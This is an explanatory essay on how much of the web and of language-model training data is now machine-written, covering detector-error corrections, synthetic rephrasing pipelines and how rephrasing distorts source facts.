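# Machine-written text in language-model training data and the loss of a human author behind it

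## How language models learn from text and what an author adds to it

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large collection of existing text, its training corpus. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People wrote nearly everything in the early training corpora. Models now write some of the text on the web, though researchers disagree about how much, and the companies that build models also generate text, which they call synthetic data, to train the next ones. Both kinds are machine-written text, meaning text that a language model produced or substantially rewrote.

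Computer scientists became interested in machine-written text when they found that rare words and facts can disappear from models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models, an effect they call model collapse. Philosophers had already asked whether a sentence can mean anything if nobody meant it, a question that also applies to this text. More recently, experimenters have begun tracing how values expressed in one model's text reappear in a model that learned from it. All of this work depends on what a human author contributes to a text, and understanding that requires knowing what a model learns from text.

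### Predicting the next word

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the opening "So long and thanks for" as an example. With a toy vocabulary of four words, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

Training uses text whose next word is already there on the page. The training program compares the model's prediction with the word that actually follows and computes a penalty, the cross-entropy loss. For a stretch of $T$ tokens it is

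$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_t)$$

where $p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_t)$ is the probability that the model gave to the right word. If the page continues with "all", the penalty at that position is $-\ln 0.44$, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the penalty is about 2.53. The program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, so that the word on the page becomes more probable next time. Over a whole corpus the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus: if "all" follows that opening in 44 cases out of 100, the best prediction for "all" is 0.44. Who wrote the words, and why, and whether they are true, does not enter the formula.

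This first and longest stage is called pretraining. Training corpora now contain trillions to tens of trillions of tokens, according to Jurafsky and Martin. Open models draw mainly on Common Crawl, a non-profit's series of web snapshots, plus Wikipedia and books. Developers remove duplicates, boilerplate, adult pages and toxic language. These filters concern quality and safety, so a fluent machine-written page can pass them all.

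A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers put it through post-training. They train it on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses in which a judge has picked the better one, and then on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, rewarding it for correct ones. The judge who compares the responses may be a person or another language model.

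To write, the model picks a token at random according to its probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Plain sampling of this kind works badly, because the many improbable tokens together come up often enough to produce odd sentences. The usual remedy is a setting called temperature, written $\tau$. The model computes a raw score $u_i$ for each token, and the sampling program divides the scores by $\tau$ before it turns them into probabilities:

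$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

At $\tau = 1$ the probabilities don't change. At $\tau = 0.5$ the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 and that of "that" falls from 0.08 to 0.02. At $\tau = 0.1$ "all" reaches 0.95, and "your" and "that" fall almost to zero. So even a model that matched its corpus perfectly would write text with fewer rare words than the corpus if it were sampled at a low temperature.

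### What stands behind an ordinary sentence

Suppose a woman buys a kettle and the lid starts to leak after a month. She concludes that the seal is faulty, wants to warn other buyers, and writes in a review, "The lid leaks after a month." A model that later trains on her review gets those six words but has no access to the kettle or her annoyance.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes this chain with a framework from the philosophy of action. A writer has beliefs $B$ about the world and desires $D$ about how it should be. From these the writer forms a communicative intention $I$, an aim to get something across to a reader, and the intention leads to an utterance $U$:

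$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot \mid I)$$

A corpus holds only the utterances, from a great many writers who disagree with one another. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, put the same point as an average. The probability of a text $z$ in the corpus is the probability that a writer with beliefs $w$ would produce it, averaged over all the belief states that writers have:

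$$p(z) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w)}\left[\,p(z \mid w)\,\right]$$

Their example of $z$ is "We swung our swords. That was ever so long ago." A legendary Viking is more likely to produce it than someone reviewing a coffee maker, but both count towards the total. The corpus doesn't record which of them was speaking.

A writer's beliefs still show in the text, because one writer's sentences tend to agree with each other. Andreas tested this on an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its imaginary authors believed one set of propositions, some believed a different set, and some believed both sets, including the contradictions between them. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, with no author labels, and trained a small language model on them. Of the articles the model then wrote, 31% were consistent with the first kind of author, 33% with the second, and the other 36% only with authors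 who believed both sets. A simple classifier could identify the type of author from the model's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that internal state to the average for the first kind of author, the model produced that author's propositions 89% of the time.

Andreas presents this as a toy example, but he also recounts an experiment that gives similar evidence from real writers. Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the model came to track whether a review was favourable, and it predicted the positive or negative rating of film reviews with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the model write praise or complaint.

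The encyclopedia experiment is important for understanding machine-written text because its "authors" were a few lines of code that drew propositions from lists, and nobody meant what the articles said. The model still picked up the authors' "beliefs", because the articles had the internal consistency that beliefs normally produce. Andreas also conceded in 2022, as a minor caveat, that his account simplifies real corpora, which contain some text written with no particular communicative intention and some produced by automated processes.

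### What stands behind a machine-written sentence

A model's sentence starts with a prompt, the text that a person or program gives the model to continue or answer. The weights turn the prompt into probabilities, and the sampling program draws tokens from those probabilities. An editor may then look over the result.

The kettle's owner believed that the lid leaked before she wrote about it. Andreas points out that a model sampling text does not begin with a commitment to any particular set of beliefs. His example is a text that starts "The best evidence that rutabagas are". If the model happens to sample "sentient" next, it will go on to write as an author who thinks that vegetables have feelings, because people in its corpus who write one such thing tend to write others. The belief appears after the word and because of it. Likewise, a model asked only for a kettle review may write a complaint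 or a recommendation, and no actual lid affects which one it writes.

That description best fits a model that has only been pretrained and is given a prompt with little detail. Post-training gives a model a fairly consistent way of answering, so the first few tokens determine less of what follows. A detailed prompt matters even more, because it can contain a real person's observations and aims. Much machine-written text therefore has some human belief behind it, though the amount varies enormously.

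### Five degrees of human contribution

The kettle can serve for the whole range.

1. A model edits human text. The owner writes her review and has a model correct the grammar. The observation, the aim and most of the words are hers.
2. A person edits model text. She asks for a kettle review, gets a draft that praises the lid, strikes out the praise and puts in the leak. Most of the wording comes from the model, but someone who knows the kettle has passed it.
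3. A model rephrases a human document. A developer's program takes her published review as its source text and has a model recast it as questions and answers for training. The claims are still hers. The wording is not, and she will probably never see it.
4. A model writes from a detailed human instruction. She asks for 120 words to warn other buyers that the lid leaks after a month and that the shop refused a refund. She supplies the message and the model finds the words, perhaps along with a claim she never made.
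5. Nobody reads the text before publication. A shop's script sends 4,000 product names to a model and posts whatever comes back. Nobody involved has boiled water in the kettle or checks what the review claims about it.

Researchers who build detectors of machine-written text make similar distinctions. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) distinguishes between text in which a model reorganises a person's draft or facts and text for which the model was given only a topic and supplied the content itself. The detection contest described in *Unibuc* (2026) had six classes, including human text that a model polished, model text that a person edited, and "deeply mixed" text in which the two alternate with no clear boundary.

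The order of the five is rough, and they can overlap. For example, a rephrased document often goes unread too, because a developer who has a model rephrase millions of web pages cannot read the results. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, argues that no single scale could work, because how a text was produced is separate from how carefully anyone checked it. He uses three scales: generation from G0 (fully human) to G5 (a multi-step pipeline), review from E0 (none) to E4 (independent validation), and control from C0 (fully human) to C4 (a largely autonomous pipeline). The shop's reviews would get E0 and C4. Xexéo gives his own article G4, E3 and C2, meaning that a model generated it in a long conversation he guided, and he then reviewed all of it. The article still has an author in the ordinary sense of someone who takes responsibility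 for its claims.

"No human author" thus accurately describes the shop's reviews, but in other cases human authorship is a matter of degree. People did contribute indirectly to the shop's reviews, since someone wrote the script, hoping to sell kettles, and millions of people wrote the corpus from which the model learned. But no one both believed what a particular review states and wanted a reader to know it.

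Attempts to measure the human contribution from the finished text have so far run into trouble. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) uses an "edit ratio", the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced to get from the human version to the edited one, divided by the length of the longer version. Human text scores 0, and by convention fully generated text scores 1. The measure is clear and easy to compute, but it counts words without accounting for claims, so a thorough rephrasing of the kettle review could score close to 1 even though every fact in it came from the owner. As the title indicates, models leave a recognisable style when they write but no consistent one when they edit.

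Another approach credits a person with more of a text the better the prompt predicts it. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) show in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* that the same articles averaged 85% human or 15% human depending only on which prompt was on record. They also argue that if a machine could have written the prompt too, any method that uses only the transcript must, in the worst case, be wrong by half of the contribution at stake. Knowing what a person added requires a record of how the text was produced, and web pages rarely include one.

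### Two questions about text without an author

It is disputed whether the shop's kettle review means anything. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, illustrate the possibilities with two examples. A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare is still about Shakespeare, even if the machine made it by accident, because it descends from words that an author meant. Sand that the wind has blown into the shape of the same sentence is about nothing, although a passer-by could read it. The dispute over whether a model's output is more like the photocopy or the sand is about where its words came from.

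The review's origin has no direct effect on what a later model learns from it. The loss depends only on the words, so two corpora that match word for word will train the same model, given the same settings and random choices, whoever or whatever wrote them. Origin can make a difference only by changing which words appear, how often, and alongside which other words. There is good reason to expect that it does. Low sampling temperatures make rare words less frequent, and the shop's script produces complaints about lids regardless of which lids leak.

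Whether a text means anything and what a model learns from it are separate questions. A million photocopies of the owner's review would all mean what she meant, but a model trained on a corpus that included them would learn that people write about leaking kettles far more often than they do. The sentence in the sand may mean nothing, but if a camera transcribed it into a corpus, it would change the model's weights exactly as the same sentence from a biography would in its place.

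## How much of the web is now written by machines

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of web pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. Other recent estimates range from 10% of English pages to about half of newly published articles. Most of them use pages from Common Crawl, the web archive that open models mostly draw on. The estimates differ partly because researchers counted different things and partly because the software that detects machine-written text makes mistakes.

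### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Web pages rarely carry a record of how anyone produced them, so researchers run the text through a detector, a program that classifies text as human or machine-written from patterns in the wording. A detector misses some machine-written pages and flags some human ones. Its sensitivity is the proportion of machine-written pages that it flags, and its specificity is the proportion of human pages that it correctly leaves alone. If $\theta$ is the true share of machine-written pages, the share $f$ that the detector flags is

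$$f = \theta \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{f + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. For example, suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 (both invented figures). If it flags 120 of 1,000 pages (12%), the true share is 12.8%. The detector has caught about 103 of 128 machine-written pages and wrongly flagged 17 human ones, so the misses and false alarms almost cancel out. If it flags only 30 pages (3%), the true share is 1.3%, because about 20 of those flags are false alarms.

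The accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the error rates used to calculate it. If the specificity in this example were 0.95, a flagged share of 12% would give an estimated machine-written share of 9.3%. A flagged share of 3% would give a negative estimate, a sign that the assumed error rate is wrong.

*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) estimated how many papers on the preprint server arXiv came from language models. One of its methods, which infers the share from the adjectives in titles and abstracts, attributed 13.1% of computer science review papers from 2020 to 2022 to models, though hardly anyone was writing papers with them then. After correction for these false positives, it gave 28.2% for the review papers of 2025. Pangram, a commercial detector that had raised no false alarms on the older papers, gave 43.3% for a sample from the same year.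 Both methods had error rates below 2.5% in earlier evaluations, so good scores on test data evidently don't guarantee that two methods will agree on new text.

### A quarter of the pages with enough text to judge

Visokay and colleagues drew 5.1 million pages on about 506,000 domains from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, dated January 2019 to August 2026. They ranked domains by PageRank, a score that is high when many well-linked domains link to a domain. They heavily oversampled the highest-ranked domains and reweighted the results to match the whole archive. To be eligible, a page needed at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words), excluding menus and other boilerplate. About 58% of the captured pages qualified.

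They used two detectors. Open Pangram, a small language model its developer trained on labelled examples of human, machine-edited and machine-written text, scored every page. Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, scored only pages containing some English.

The researchers measured false-alarm rates on the 30 snapshots from before 2022, which contain almost no machine-written text, so nearly every flag in them is a mistake. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the old English-only pages and 28.5% of the old pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered within domains, which suggests that the detector was reacting to site templates. As a check, the researchers ran a newer commercial version of Pangram on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of them among the 1,593 that the open version had flagged.

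To estimate sensitivity, they used collections of text of known origin. Open Pangram detected 72% of the fully machine-written English texts in the broadest of these collections, and 36% of the non-English texts in another. They then used a Bayesian model based on the correction above, which let false-alarm rates vary by language, page length, type of domain and centrality, and accounted for the uncertainty about those rates in the result.

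The estimate for August 2026 was 23.6%, with a 95% interval of 22.9 to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Working backwards from those rates gives a share of about 2% in early 2023 and 11% in early 2025. The estimates for August 2026 vary widely by kind of page:

| Kind of page | Share with machine-written or machine-edited text |
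|---|---|
| Most central domains | 11.6% |
| Least central domains | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .net | 20.4% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |
| 150 to 299 words | 16.7% |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% |

The most central domains are a few hundred platforms and institutions, such as WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union. The two least central of the study's six tiers consist of sites run by small businesses, local organisations and individuals, including a Swedish rabbit breeder and a French roofing contractor. Those two tiers hold 70.5% of eligible pages and account for about 79% of the increase since December 2021. Most of the differences in the table remain when the researchers give every group the same mix of pages. For example, the gap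 between .com and .gov falls only from about 24 points to 19. The size of the language gap is less certain because the detector is much weaker outside English. Under other reasonable settings of the model, the figure for pages without English ranged from 13.3% to 18.4%.

The uncertainty about the overall share is wider than the published interval. The main model assumes that the detectors' error rates changed only once, after 2021. If a detector flags more pages in 2026 than in 2024, either more pages are machine-written or the detector is making more false alarms, perhaps because people have begun to write more like the models they use. Researchers cannot tell which from the unlabelled pages. In a pilot on a subsample, Visokay and colleagues let the false-alarm rate vary over time. That version fitted the data about as well and gave a final share of between 9 and 22%, depending on how freely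 the rate could vary. The variants with a single change mostly gave 22 to 24%, and a version with no change gave 27.7% but fitted much worse.

The second detector, Binoculars, performed at about the level of chance on real web pages and flagged only 8 to 13% of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged, so in practice the estimate depends on Open Pangram alone. I trust the steep rise and the ranking of the groups, which hold up across the model's plausible variants, more than the 24% figure.

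The 24% also covers very different degrees of human contribution. It includes both the kettle owner's review, after a model has corrected her grammar, and the reviews that the shop's script posts without anyone reading them. The share of pages with no human author must therefore be smaller than 24%.

He, Ardi and colleagues (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, come closer to measuring machine writing on the web by looking for whole sites whose prose is mostly machine-written with little human input. Their program ran the detector Binoculars on 15 pages per site and judged the site from the spread of scores, which reduces the effect of mistakes on single pages. It wrongly flagged about 0.1% of human sites from 2014, and under 1% of test sites on which a model had polished human text. Of 117,069 sites from snapshots between 2020 and 2026, 7.3% were mostly machine-written. About 80% of these had a clear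 financial motive, compared with 60% of the others, which fits the high share on .com domains. One group of 18 sites shares an advertising account and holds over 290,000 posts. Each site credits all of its articles to a single invented author with a generated portrait.

The 7.3% figure is a lower bound because Binoculars misses text from the newest models. When the researchers built test sites with GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, their program detected none of the sites.

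### Why a study of the same archive found 10%

For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of machine authorship. They used the same archive and main detector, Open Pangram, as Visokay and colleagues. Because the Pew sample was only in English, its 10% should be compared with Visokay and colleagues' 32.8% for English-only pages, a larger gap than the one between the two studies' headline figures.

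Detector error explains little of it. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* reports that the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and does not correct the published shares for this. Correcting them with a specificity of 0.99 and Open Pangram's sensitivity of 0.72 on English test data would give a share of 12.7%. The corrected share would reach 32.8% only if the detector had caught about 28% of machine-written pages.

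The choice of pages and text explains more of the gap. Visokay and colleagues dropped the 42% of captures with too little main text, while the Pew researchers report no minimum length. If English pages passed the length test at the average rate, and the dropped pages held no machine-written text, putting them back would reduce the 32.8% figure to about 19%. The Pew researchers also ran the detector on each page's whole body text, which normally includes menus and footers that can mask the article's style.

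The two teams also set different thresholds for the detector. Open Pangram gives each text a score from 0 to 1, and the Pew team flagged pages that scored 0.2 or higher, which they chose to match the results of Pangram's commercial detector. Visokay and colleagues chose a threshold that would flag 1% of human text in a test collection, but it flagged 4.5% of old English web pages. Their setup therefore flags pages more readily than Pew's.

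Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would flag 13 to 19% of pages if they counted every English capture and did not extract the main text. Pew's 10% lies below this range, although they write that the range "brackets" it. The thresholds may account for the remaining difference.

Pew's way of counting is more natural for someone who wants to know how often a random English web address leads to machine-written text. The eligible pages of Visokay and colleagues more closely resemble the raw material of training corpora, because developers who assemble those corpora also extract the main text and discard very short pages.

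### Why the total can rise while the share of new articles stays flat

Both figures cover all the pages on the web at one time, most of which may be years old. The share among newly published pages is much higher. In Pew Research Center's July 2026 sample, 35% of the pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release showed signs of machine authorship. Dolezal and colleagues found a similar share, 35%, among newly published websites. However, only 10 to 15% of pages have a publication date, and Pew cautions that these dated pages are not a random subset.

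Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* reports that Graphite, a digital marketing agency, sampled 55,400 English articles and listicles and ran them through three detectors. Each piece had at least 100 words and a publication date between January 2020 and March 2026. Machine-written articles made up 35.9% of new ones within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years. The share has stayed at about half since early 2025.

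A flat flow is compatible with a rising stock. Suppose that a share $s$ of existing pages is machine-written, that the web grows by a fraction $g$ each year, and that a share $f$ of the new pages is machine-written. After a year the stock's share is

$$s' = \frac{s + g f}{1 + g}$$

Suppose 10% of web pages are machine-written, the web grows by 20% a year, and machines write half of the new pages. The machine-written share of the web rises to 16.7% after one year, 22.2% after two, and 26.9% after three. It keeps rising as long as it is lower than the machine-written share of new pages.

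In this example, the yearly increase shrinks from 6.7 points to 4.6, while Visokay and colleagues found that the real increase almost doubled. A constant flow at a constant rate of growth can't produce that acceleration, so something else must also be happening, unless the detector is the cause. Graphite counts only articles and listicles, and machine writing may still be spreading among other kinds of page, such as product descriptions and company sites. Existing sites are changing too. He and colleagues examined 34,172 sites that had pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release, and on 14% of them the later pages looked distinctly more machine-written. Among sites in Bing's search results, the median machine-dominated site had 2.3 times as many newly archived pages after ChatGPT's release as before, compared with 0.7 times for other sites.

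The plateau might also be partly due to detectors missing text from new models. He and colleagues found that, among sites Common Crawl first archived in a given half-year, the machine-dominated share rose from 2.0% in late 2022 to 25.0% in early 2025, but had fallen to 20.9% by early 2026. They suspect that Binoculars was missing text from newer models, and the early 2026 figure also comes from relatively few sites. Graphite's series is less vulnerable to this problem because one of its detectors is Pangram. In a small test by He and colleagues, Pangram's commercial version recognised all 660 blog posts from a website builder whose latest output Binoculars could not detect. But Graphite's series has no published margin of error, so "about half" could hide a slow rise or fall.

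### What reaches a training corpus

Developers filter web pages for quality and safety before training language models on them. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), a study of such filtering, defines high-quality text as human-written, continuous English, but most quality checks cannot test whether a human wrote the text.

Of the 50 million pages from recent snapshots that He and colleagues filtered, 92% had English text and 32% had at least 200 tokens of it. They then applied the quality filter of Dolma, an open training corpus. The filter drops lines that don't end in punctuation and rejects pages with heavy repetition, too few common English words or too many bullet points. That left 27% of the pages. Removing pages that mostly repeated others on the same site left 21%.

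The length requirement removed far more pages than the quality filter, which passed about 85% of the pages that were long enough. Fluent machine prose has none of the faults the quality filter checks for. Every machine-dominated site that He and colleagues identified had at least 15 pages that survived all of these steps, though they did not compare the pass rates of human-written and machine-written pages.

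Deduplication probably removes little machine-written text, because it catches copies, and a model that writes thousands of articles on one subject words each a little differently. It does remove repeated human text, such as a press release that fifty sites have reprinted, so it could raise the machine-written share.

Other filtering choices also change the machine-written share. Visokay and colleagues estimate that keeping only pages of 300 words or more would raise it from 23.6% to 30.2%, and that keeping only English pages would raise it to 32.8%. Favouring university and government sites would lower it sharply.

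Some developers also train a classifier to pick out good pages, and the training examples may tilt it towards machine-written text. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that the classifier for the open dataset DCLM learned from instruction data generated by language models as examples of good text, and from ordinary web pages as examples of bad text. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes filtering with the DCLM classifier, whose good examples also include popular explanations from the web forum Reddit, and with a second classifier trained on synthetic data and on pages that a language model had rated as educational. Judging from these examples, a classifier trained this way could easily come to prefer pages that resemble a chatbot's answers, but neither paper reports testing this on machine-written web pages.

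The machine-written share of a training corpus also depends on the age of its snapshots. Developers often pool many years of Common Crawl, and the older snapshots contain almost no machine-written text. For example, a corpus that took equal numbers of pages from early 2023, early 2025 and August 2026 would have a machine-written share of roughly 12%, half that of the newest snapshot. The share of tokens, which is what matters in training, is probably higher than the share of pages, because long pages are about twice as likely as short ones to contain machine-written text.

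All of these are inferences about training corpora from measurements of the web. None of the studies here ran a detector over a finished pretraining dataset and reported the machine-written share. Researchers could do this for open datasets, with the same corrections for detector error. Outsiders cannot test the closed corpora behind most commercial models, and the machine-written share of those corpora is not public. Surveys of the web would also miss the text that developers generate themselves for training.

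## Text that developers generate for training

Arcee AI trained its open model Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens, and language models probably wrote about 40% of them. Arcee drew these tokens from a mix of 20 trillion, of which the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). DatologyAI made about 6.5 trillion by rephrasing web pages and 1 trillion by similar methods in several languages, and another 800 billion were computer code. Its own *Eating the Rainbow* gives a higher figure, more than 10 trillion synthetic tokens alongside 10 trillion from the web, which would make the share about half. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that NVIDIA generated 2.1 trillion new tokens by running five rephrasing prompts over pages from 110 Common Crawl snapshots.

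The methods differ in their inputs and instructions, but the basic procedure is much the same. A program picks an input $s$, such as a web page or a topic, and inserts it into a prompt $c$. A model samples a text $U$, and a filter $g$ accepts or rejects it:

$$s \sim p_{\text{source}}, \qquad U \sim p_{\text{model}}(\cdot \mid c, s), \qquad \text{keep } U \text{ if } g(U, s) = 1$$

Developers choose the sources, the prompt, the model and the filter, and a program repeats the process of generating and filtering text millions of times. Each text comes from a prompt and an input, rather than from a writer's intention as in Andreas's account of ordinary writing.

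### Rephrasing web pages

Developers began rephrasing web pages on a large scale because they were running short of good ones. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developers of leading web datasets had raised quality by discarding 90% of the data, which left too little for a training run of 15 trillion tokens. A model can reword one good page in several ways and tidy up pages that a filter would reject.

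*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up. A small model, Mistral 7B, is given a Common Crawl page of up to 2,000 tokens and prompted to write a full article with the same content in the style of Wikipedia. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 makes rare words rarer, and the program also excludes the least likely tokens at each step. A light filter then removes articles that are far too short or too long, but it does not compare them with the original pages. The resulting articles average about 550 tokens.

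NVIDIA uses five prompts to have a model rewrite web pages as questions and answers, a textbook-like passage, a condensed version, a Wikipedia-style paraphrase or a list of facts. Two of the prompts include an instruction not to add anything that isn't on the page. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B did the rewriting for the data in *Nemotron 3 Nano*. NVIDIA publishes much of this text, and other developers train on it. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a training mix that repeats NVIDIA's synthetic text and its best web pages several times and leaves out the large pools of medium-quality pages.

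Developers can now rephrase web text cheaply. For *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues used SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, to rewrite web pages as maths problems, lists of frequently asked questions, tables and tutorials. The resulting dataset, FinePhrase, holds 1.35 billion texts and 486 billion tokens, which would take a person about 2,800 years to read at 250 words a minute, day and night. Generating it took the equivalent of about 14,700 hours on one high-end graphics chip, or roughly $37,000 at an assumed price of $2.50 an hour. An earlier dataset, REWIRE, made with a 70-billion-parameter model, took about 352,000 hours for 400 billion tokens.

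### Textbooks, questions and personas

Microsoft's Phi models made textbook-style training data popular in 2023. Kang and colleagues use a program to produce it in two steps. The program first sends a model a web page, with instructions to imagine that it is "a prolific author" and outline a ten-chapter textbook for one of four audiences: schoolchildren, students, experts or the general public. It then sends only the outline, with instructions to write one chapter that includes exercises and answers for the reader. The chapters average about 450 tokens, and the only check is the same light filter.

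The original page therefore influences a chapter only through the outline. In one of the published outlines, for a textbook on the Baltimore Orioles baseball team's spring training, the model lists the Gulf Coast League, which was a minor league, as one of the team's two main training fields. The model that writes the chapter has no way to detect the mistake and is instructed to expand on it.

Question-and-answer pairs stay closer to their source. NVIDIA's prompt asks for up to eight questions about a page, with answers, in varied forms such as yes/no, multiple choice and comparison. Developers want such text partly because people mostly use models in conversation, while only 2.7% of web data is conversational, according to *BeyondWeb* (2025). Other sets start from problems instead of pages. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an NVIDIA set in which Qwen3 and DeepSeek models expanded high-quality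 mathematics and science problems, over several rounds, into harder multiple-choice questions with worked solutions. Anyone who releases a model trained on that set must follow the licence terms of both Qwen and DeepSeek, so the companies behind those models keep some legal control over how the text is used, although nobody at either company wrote it.

If a program sends one prompt to a model a million times, many of the answers will resemble each other. Simulated personas are one remedy. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's tool for building synthetic datasets, in which the prompt has blanks for details such as a persona's age, the audience or the goal. The tool fills these with random draws from distributions the user sets. For kettle reviews, the draws might produce a mildly annoyed retired teacher of 67, and the model would write her complaint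 about a kettle that doesn't exist. Validation programs can then check the output, for example by testing whether generated code runs, and a second model can score each text against a list of criteria. The tool exports the texts that pass and keeps the rejected ones with the reasons they failed.

### Documents written to a specification of character

Developers also generate text to shape how a model behaves. In Constitutional AI, a post-training method that Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, developers write a list of principles. A model answers a request, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developers then train a model on the rewritten answers. Later, a model compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices replace those of human judges.

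A developer can produce whole documents in a similar way. The developer starts with a written specification of the model's intended character, which might include admitting its mistakes. A language model lists situations in which this trait would matter, such as a bookkeeping error that nobody else has noticed, and for each one writes a news story, a dialogue or an essay in which an AI system behaves as specified. A judging model then rejects any document that contradicts the specification. The remaining documents resemble ordinary web text, so developers can use them in pretraining too. Measuring how far they affect a later model's values and conduct requires separate experiments. Published counts like the 8 trillion tokens for Trinity, which are web, code and science text, are little help in estimating how much character-shaping text developers generate.

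### One paragraph in a rephrasing pipeline

One of the pages behind FinePhrase is about the architect Paul Revere Williams. Niklaus and colleagues name only the archive file that contained it, but the headline and details match a story that Karen Grigsby Bates wrote for the American broadcaster NPR, available as KBIA's *A Trailblazing Black Architect Who Helped Shape L.A* (2012). Bates begins with how much he designed, "some 2,500 buildings", most of them in and around Los Angeles. She then says he was a pioneer in doing so because he was African-American. He became the first black member of the American Institute of Architects in 1923 and its first black fellow in 1957.

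The prompt was to write a word problem with several steps of arithmetic. SmolLM2 instead wrote a question about who Williams was and why he mattered, with a three-sentence "solution" that contained no arithmetic.

| | Bates's story | SmolLM2's maths version |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of the Institute | First black member, 1923 | The same |
| Fellowship | First black fellow, 1957 | Missing |
| Number of buildings | "some 2,500" | "more than 2,500" |
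| Location | Most in and around Los Angeles | "some 2,000 in Los Angeles" |
| Emphasis | What he achieved despite racism | Famous clients and his place in architectural history |
| Voice | A reporter telling a story to listeners | An answer in an exam |
| Reason for writing | His granddaughter's new book about him | A prompt for a maths problem |

The model kept most of the claims but did not preserve the hedging. Bates used "some" to mark 2,500 as approximate. The model changed this to "more than" and put "some" in front of 2,000, a figure that isn't in her story. She also wrote that Williams chose to build family houses "perhaps" because he was orphaned before he turned four. The maths version leaves out this explanation.

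Bates wrote that Ellen DeGeneres and Andy Garcia had lived in Williams houses in recent years. SmolLM2's table version lists both as Williams's clients, although he died in 1980. In the FAQ version, Williams went to college, which Bates doesn't mention.

Kang and colleagues give a similar example, an advertisement for a Porsche part that offers "100% more cooling area than the stock unit". In the question-and-answer version generated by Mistral 7B, the question is what the stock unit's cooling area is, and the answer is that it is 100% more than that of the stock unit. The model's Wikipedia-style article gives the measurements correctly. But it repeats as fact the seller's claim that the part has 35% more cooling area than any competitor's, and it lacks the shop-page layout that would have shown readers that the claim came from the seller.

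These are single examples, but errors are common in FinePhrase's maths format. When Niklaus and colleagues checked 10,000 maths texts written by SmolLM2, only 57.3% of the equations were correct, and 23% of the texts contained no digits.

### What synthetic text does for a model

Models trained partly on such text still often do better. Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters and measured their loss on human-written text. Training on rephrased web pages alone worked no better than training on unfiltered web pages, and training on machine-written textbooks alone worked notably worse. But with large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web pages reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web pages alone. The best share of rephrased text was about 30%.

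Niklaus and colleagues used 12 benchmarks instead, mostly question-answering tests. A small model trained on DCLM, a carefully filtered web dataset, averaged 13.8 points, while a model trained half on web pages and half on tables that SmolLM2 had made from web pages averaged 17.2. Across the four formats, scores were highest when synthetic text made up 60 to 80% of the training data.

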